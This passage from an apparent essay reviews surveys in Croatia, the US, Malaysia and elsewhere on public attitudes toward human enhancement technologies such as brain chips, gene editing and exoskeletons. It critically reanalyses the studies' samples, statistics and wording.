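| Health | Adjusting the body to preserve health and prevent disease | 63.4% | 22.1% | 14.5% |
| Physical | Above-average strength and endurance | 68.3% | 20.4% | 11.3% |
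| Existential | Revival after death, if the body has been frozen (cryonics) | 75.2% | 14.5% | 10.4% |

Clear majorities refused each of the five. Health attracted the most interest, but only about one person in seven was willing. The "cognitive" statement was about controlling devices, so the survey doesn't show how many Croatians would like to be more intelligent.

Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues find it paradoxical that more respondents would accept cryonics, the most radical option, than thought control or contactless payment. They suggest that radical technologies may mobilise a particular group of people. But the gap between 10.4% and 8.9% is only seven or eight people out of 500. Cryonics also requires less of a living person than an implant does, because the body is frozen only after death.

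The paper doesn't explain how the researchers found their 500 respondents, so it is unclear how well the sample represents Croatia. The mention of AI may also have put some people off. Someone with a pacemaker who would gladly accept a better one might still refuse to "augment" their body "with artificial intelligence".

### Young Croatians are less sure

The researchers compared people aged 15 to 34 with everyone older and found significant differences on three of the five statements.

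| Purpose | Refuse: under 35 / older | Undecided: under 35 / older | Willing: under 35 / older |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought control | 53% / 72% | 33% / 16% | 15% / 12% |
| Health | 54% / 67% | 24% / 23% | 22% / 10% |
| Strength and endurance | 45% / 71% | 40% / 16% | 15% / 12% |

On thought control and strength, a smaller share of young people than older people refused, mainly because more of the young were undecided. The share who were willing was about two points higher among the young, or roughly one person in a group of 55. Young people were clearly more willing only on health, where the statistical evidence was the weakest of the three. A common correction for chance findings across five tests requires a p-value below 0.01. Only the strength result clearly meets this (p = 0.001); the p-values were 0.010 for thought control and 0.044 for health.

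The comparison also leaves out about 218 of the 500 respondents, and the researchers don't say why. On thought control, 13% of those included were willing, but the published totals imply that only about 4% of those left out were. The people included were therefore not typical of the whole sample.

The survey supports the conclusion that young Croatians are less certain that they would refuse. Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues go further and interpret indecision as a sign of active reflection on what it means to be human. Some undecided respondents may well have had mixed feelings, like the humanities students in Krakow, but others may never have thought about the subject.

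Young people elsewhere don't necessarily welcome such ideas either. In a 2018 survey, 1,286 Poles aged 18 to 25 rated three statements about each of eight theories of education. Under the transhumanist theory, genetic and technological modification and drugs would replace traditional teaching. It was the only theory that respondents disagreed with on average, and university students disliked it more than secondary school pupils did. But someone might be willing to take a memory drug and still want schools to have teachers, so rejecting this theory doesn't necessarily mean opposing enhancement. The respondents were also volunteers who found the questionnaire through social media.

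### Treatment and enhancement

Treatment restores a normal function and enhancement goes beyond it, so the line between them depends on what counts as normal. A drug that slows ageing is an enhancement if ageing is normal and a treatment if ageing is a disease. Prevention falls in between. A vaccine, for example, gives a healthy person a resistance that people don't have naturally.

If this distinction drives opinion, the same technology should be popular as treatment and unpopular as enhancement. Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022) is a good test because it asked US adults, 10,260 of them according to Fortune (2022), about the same technologies for different purposes. One of the technologies was the robotic exoskeleton, a powered frame worn to move or lift things. Two Croatian papers, the survey above and Brstilo Lovrić, Blašković and Singbo (2025), in *Transhumanist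 Scenarios of the (Post)Human Future*, cite figures for young Croatians that seem to come from a single earlier survey.

| Technology | As treatment | As enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Brain chips, US | 77% favour helping paralysed people to move | 25% favour searching the internet by thought |
| Gene editing, US | 71% favour treating an existing disease | 74% oppose making a baby more attractive |
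| Exoskeletons, US | 79% favour helping people with physical limitations | 49% oppose extra strength for recreation |
| Implants, young Croatians | 81% accept an artificial body part after an accident | 9.6% would have a chip for opening doors or identification |

The pattern holds for all four, and support for brain chips falls by 52 points. The comparison is a little unfair, however, because regaining movement is a far greater benefit than saving a few seconds of typing. People could be weighing benefits against the risks of brain surgery without seeing a moral difference between treatment and enhancement. If so, many of them should become more supportive if the methods were safer, and 53% of Pew's respondents said that a chip for faster thinking would be more acceptable if it didn't require surgery.

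Risk is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. *Human cognitive enhancement and reprogenetic technologies in Malaysia* (Muhsin, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys from several countries in which people opposed gene editing for enhancement even assuming it would be safe. The same surveys found much more support for using it against disease.

### What the purpose leaves unexplained

In Pew's survey, 47% of adults were excited about techniques that would let some people process information far more quickly. When Pew specified a chip implanted in the brain, only 20% wanted one. The benefit was the same in both questions, so a difference in purpose can't explain the gap. Part of the gap may arise because the first question was about "some people" and the second was about the respondent.

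Attitudes also depend on the method of enhancement. While 62% thought AI-guided exoskeletons for heavy manual work were no different from other ways humans have tried to better themselves, 63% considered brain chips for faster thinking to be "meddling with nature". Both technologies would raise healthy people's abilities, but a worker can take an exoskeleton off after a shift. Control seems to matter too, since 59% would find the chips more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off.

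A medical purpose doesn't guarantee approval either. About half of US adults (49%) would not want gene editing to reduce their own baby's risk of serious disease, and most Croatians refused AI that would help preserve their health. Both cases involve changing someone who isn't yet ill. People seem most willing to accept an intervention when the patient already has a serious problem, and least willing when a device would be permanently implanted in a healthy body for a small gain.

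Some people also reject a technology for themselves without condemning it. In Pew's survey, 78% would not want a chip for faster thinking, but 56% called its widespread use a bad idea for society, so at least 22% of respondents rejected the chip for themselves without calling it bad for society. Only 13% called widespread use a good idea, and 31% were unsure.

In 2024, after Elon Musk's company Neuralink announced that it had put its device into a person's brain, YouGov found that 20% of people across 17 countries and territories would consider having a brain chip. The match with Pew's earlier 20% may be a coincidence, because considering a chip is a weaker commitment than wanting one, and YouGov did not limit its question to chips for faster thinking.

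Devices that stay outside the skull seem more popular. EconoTimes' *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices* (November 2026) reports that 39% of 500 US consumers were interested in brain sensing for sleep, focus or mood. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that ran the survey, invests in technology companies and would benefit from a large market for these devices.

### Muslim students in Malaysia

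From January to March 2025, Muhsin and colleagues surveyed 575 Muslim undergraduates at the International Islamic University Malaysia, all under 25. They asked whether it was acceptable to use three technologies to improve traits such as intelligence when there was no medical need:

- choosing among IVF embryos by DNA test: 54.8% opposed, 24.7% neutral, 20.5% in favour
- editing an embryo's genes, with changes that later generations would inherit: 69.2% opposed, 16.5% neutral, 14.3% in favour
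- implanting a chip in the brain: 75.3% opposed, 14.5% neutral, 10.0% in favour.

The paper's text makes the technologies look more popular than this because it counts neutral answers as agreement. For gene editing, it reports that 30.8% "expressed any level of agreement", about twice the share who actually agreed.

Opposition to gene editing was 14 points higher than opposition to embryo screening. The distinction between treatment and enhancement can't explain this gap, because all three questions were about enhancement. A better explanation is that editing changes an embryo, while screening only selects one. Several students wrote that God had made humans perfect or had forbidden people to change his creation, which is a stronger objection to altering an embryo than to choosing one. However, one student also rejected screening as going against God's will.

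The students' answers were probably more religious than those of other young Malaysians, because their university integrates Islamic teaching into its courses and because, before answering, they received a short overview of the technologies and their ethical and legal implications in Islam. Muhsin and colleagues warn against generalising to all Malaysian Muslims, although they also call the volunteers a "representative sample".

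Many students seem to have thought the rules bound Muslims in particular. Almost two-thirds (64.5%) thought it would be fair to ban some enhancements for Muslims while permitting them for others. Someone who objected to brain chips only because they might cause brain damage would have little reason to treat Muslims differently. Non-religious concerns were also common, and 84.7% of students expected enhancement to widen the gap between rich and poor.

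### How much does religion explain?

Highly religious Americans are much more likely to object to brain chips, but many of the least religious object too. Pew found that 81% of highly religious adults regarded brain chips for faster thinking as meddling with nature, compared with 50% of the least religious.

The Malaysian and American results on brain chips are also similar. Among those who took a side, 88% of the Malaysian students were opposed, and 81% of Americans thought the chips would be bad for society. The questions differed, so the seven-point gap is only approximate. But if religion were the main cause of opposition, the Muslim students, who had just heard about the Islamic objections, should have differed more from the American public.

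The Croatian interview study had similar results. Brstilo Lovrić and colleagues interviewed 14 people in 2023 and 2024, seven with a background in the social sciences or humanities and seven in technical fields. The paper calls them experts, but several were in their twenties, one was still a student, and participants did not need expertise in human enhancement. Nine of the 14 were not religious.

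All 14 saw benefits in bionic legs for people who can't walk and dangers in linking brains to computers. Believers worried about playing God, while non-believers worried about manipulation, lost individuality and the creation of cyborg soldiers. Marta, a psychologist who isn't religious, compared a device that changes moods on demand to cocaine, arguing that people who switch off grief can't learn from it. She would accept one only as a short-term treatment for severe mental illness.

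The authors, two of whom work at the Catholic University of Croatia, interpret enhancement partly as a loss of the sacred. Several of their interviewees reached similar conclusions for entirely secular reasons.

### Gender and science fiction

Men are usually more favourable to these technologies than women. In YouGov's international survey, 25% of men and 15% of women said they would consider a brain chip. Most men did not say they would consider one either, so the gender gap doesn't explain why most people are reluctant.

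In *Don't be too proud of this technological terror you've constructed*, Brooks, Rehbein and colleagues (2024) examined gender together with science fiction. They surveyed 6,840 people, mostly fans of anime (Japanese animation), *Star Wars* fans and "furries" (fans of animal characters with human traits). The rest were students at a university in east Texas. To measure support for transhumanism, the researchers wrote a scale of five statements beginning "I believe people should...", which respondents rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

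| Item | Average |
|---|---|
| "support cloning to extend life" | 3.37 |
| "use gene therapies to ward against aging" | 4.31 |
| "upload one's mind to a supercomputer before death" | 3.65 |
| "use nanotechnology enhance human abilities" | 4.59 |
| "use technology to evolve humankind" | 4.90 |

A person's score is the average of the five ratings. People who agreed with one item tended to agree with the others, so the scale seems to measure a general attitude. The vaguest item was the most popular, while mind uploading scored below the midpoint of 4 even in a sample made up mostly of fans. The wording may have lowered its score, because someone can defend a person's right to upload their mind without believing people *should* do it.

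The researchers compared men with everyone else, a group that included women and non-binary people.

| Group | People | Men | Not men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Star Wars* fans | 236 | 5.00 | 4.48 | 0.52 |
| Furries | 1,507 | 4.52 | 4.47 | 0.05 |
| Anime fans | 4,770 | 4.24 | 3.74 | 0.50 |
| University students | 327 | 3.32 | 2.78 | 0.54 |

The gender gap was slightly larger among students and *Star Wars* fans than among anime fans, and there was no gap among furries. Brooks and colleagues conclude that only anime fans had a gap, because the others were not statistically significant. But the gaps among students and *Star Wars* fans missed significance because those samples were much smaller and the researchers applied a strict correction for testing many pairs of groups. The results are compatible with a gap of about half a point in every group except furries.

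Fandom mattered much more than gender. *Star Wars* fans who weren't men scored 4.48, well above male students at 3.32. The student sample had few men, which lowered its average, but giving it the same share of men as the *Star Wars* sample would raise that average only from 2.89 to about 3.08, still 1.7 points below the *Star Wars* average. In the full analysis, group membership accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores and gender for 0.4%, so scores varied far more within groups than between them.

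People who already like the idea of changing the body may choose stories about it, so these results don't show that science fiction converts people to transhumanism. The students came from a conservative region, and some may have been *Star Wars* fans too, since nobody asked them which stories they enjoyed. Furries scored nearly as high as *Star Wars* fans, although their fandom isn't about spaceships or cyborgs. The researchers suggest that furries already play with the idea of a different body, since many create an animal character that represents an ideal self.

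### The reasons students gave

Science fiction can frighten people as well as inspire them. For *Surplus Improvement*, Adam Sinicki, then a student at the University of Surrey in England, held four focus groups with 19 students, apparently in December 2008. Only one of them had come across the word "transhumanism", so the students relied on television, novels and existing medicine to judge it. When asked whether he agreed with enhancing humans, one replied, "No. Because I watch Heroes [...] and it's not good," referring to a television series about people with superpowers. Others compared brain chips to stories in which a central computer controls everyone.

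Most of their objections were about society. All four groups worried that only the rich could afford enhancement, which might divide humanity into a superior class and everyone else. Some expected armies to misuse enhancement, or governments to use a communication chip for mind control. Others thought people who lived much longer would exhaust resources and hold on to the best jobs.

Effort also mattered to them. Anthony accepted computer games that train the brain, because the result depends on how hard a person tries, but he objected to an injection that gives strength without work. This is another reason to separate enhancement from treatment, because buying stronger muscles gives a runner an unfair advantage that a paralysed patient doesn't get from walking again.

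No one in the groups objected on religious grounds, although some expected other people to. One student, Bethan, found a brain chip more acceptable than gene doping because it doesn't change a person biologically. The Malaysian students ranked the two kinds of technology the other way round, so people who agree that altering the body is wrong can still disagree about what alters it most.

The discussions lasted about 40 minutes and followed a prepared information sheet, so they show how students reason about an unfamiliar idea rather than what they had long believed. Sinicki admits to sympathising with transhumanism and finding some arguments against it senseless. If that affected the discussions, it should have made the students sound more favourable, yet most were opposed.

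### People who want to go further

Transhumanists hope for many of the changes that these students feared. For the York University (Toronto) doctoral dissertation *Implications of Transhumanist Future Visions on Present-Day Social and Technological Innovation*, Jeffrey (2025) interviewed 14 people in 2021 and 2022 who were transhumanists or closely associated with the movement. Their visions included sharper minds, much longer lives and uploaded consciousness. Transhumanists believe that the limits of the human body are themselves the problem. On that view, it makes little difference whether a technology brings someone up to normal or takes them beyond it.

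Most of Jeffrey's interviewees were middle-aged or older white men, so enthusiasm for changing the body isn't confined to the young. But Jeffrey first approached well-known figures, who tend to be older because they have spent years promoting the idea, and then asked them to recommend others. The sample therefore can't show who supports transhumanism in general.

Jeffrey's interviewees were not a united group. Some people with transhumanist views avoid the label because they consider it stigmatising. Jeffrey had planned to concentrate on AI but broadened the project. Many interviewees had strong opinions about superintelligence when asked, but their own interests ranged over many other technologies. A transhumanist may care much more about an anti-ageing pill than about a machine that surpasses humanity.

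### Is merging with machines an answer or a second threat?

According to Gizmodo, Musk believes that brain implants will one day allow a "symbiosis" between humans and AI. The hope is that people who can think together with a machine will keep up with superintelligence. Neuralink's mission covers both treatment and enhancement. As Pew Research Center quotes it, the company wants to help people with unmet medical needs now and "unlock human potential tomorrow".

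None of the surveys above asked whether respondents would accept an implant to keep up with superintelligence. Pew asked about implants for faster thinking, and the Croatian survey asked about implants for controlling devices. The Sentience Institute's survey asked about bans on both enhanced humans and AI smarter than humans, but it did not present enhancement as a defence against such AI.

Comments about implants suggest that many people see a second threat, which is losing control to a machine or its owner. Petra, a Croatian engineer or computer specialist in or near her fifties, objected that the computer would control the part of the person it was embedded in. Luka, from the social sciences and humanities group, feared that whoever made the technology could control people's thoughts for profit. Sinicki's students feared that governments would control people's thoughts. People have similar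 fears about superintelligence, but an implant would be inside their heads.

Such answers might change if the alternative were worse, just as support for banning powerful AI depended heavily on the other options respondents had. A pollster could tell a random half of a sample that superintelligence exists and that people without implants can't compete with it, then ask both halves whether they would want a chip. If many more people in the first half said yes, it would show that they saw merging with AI as a remedy, perhaps a desperate one.

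People might also accept implants without liking them. Most of Sinicki's students said they would consider enhancement if everyone else was using it. In Pew's survey, 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became widespread. Only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society, so at least 47% expected this pressure without sharing that view.
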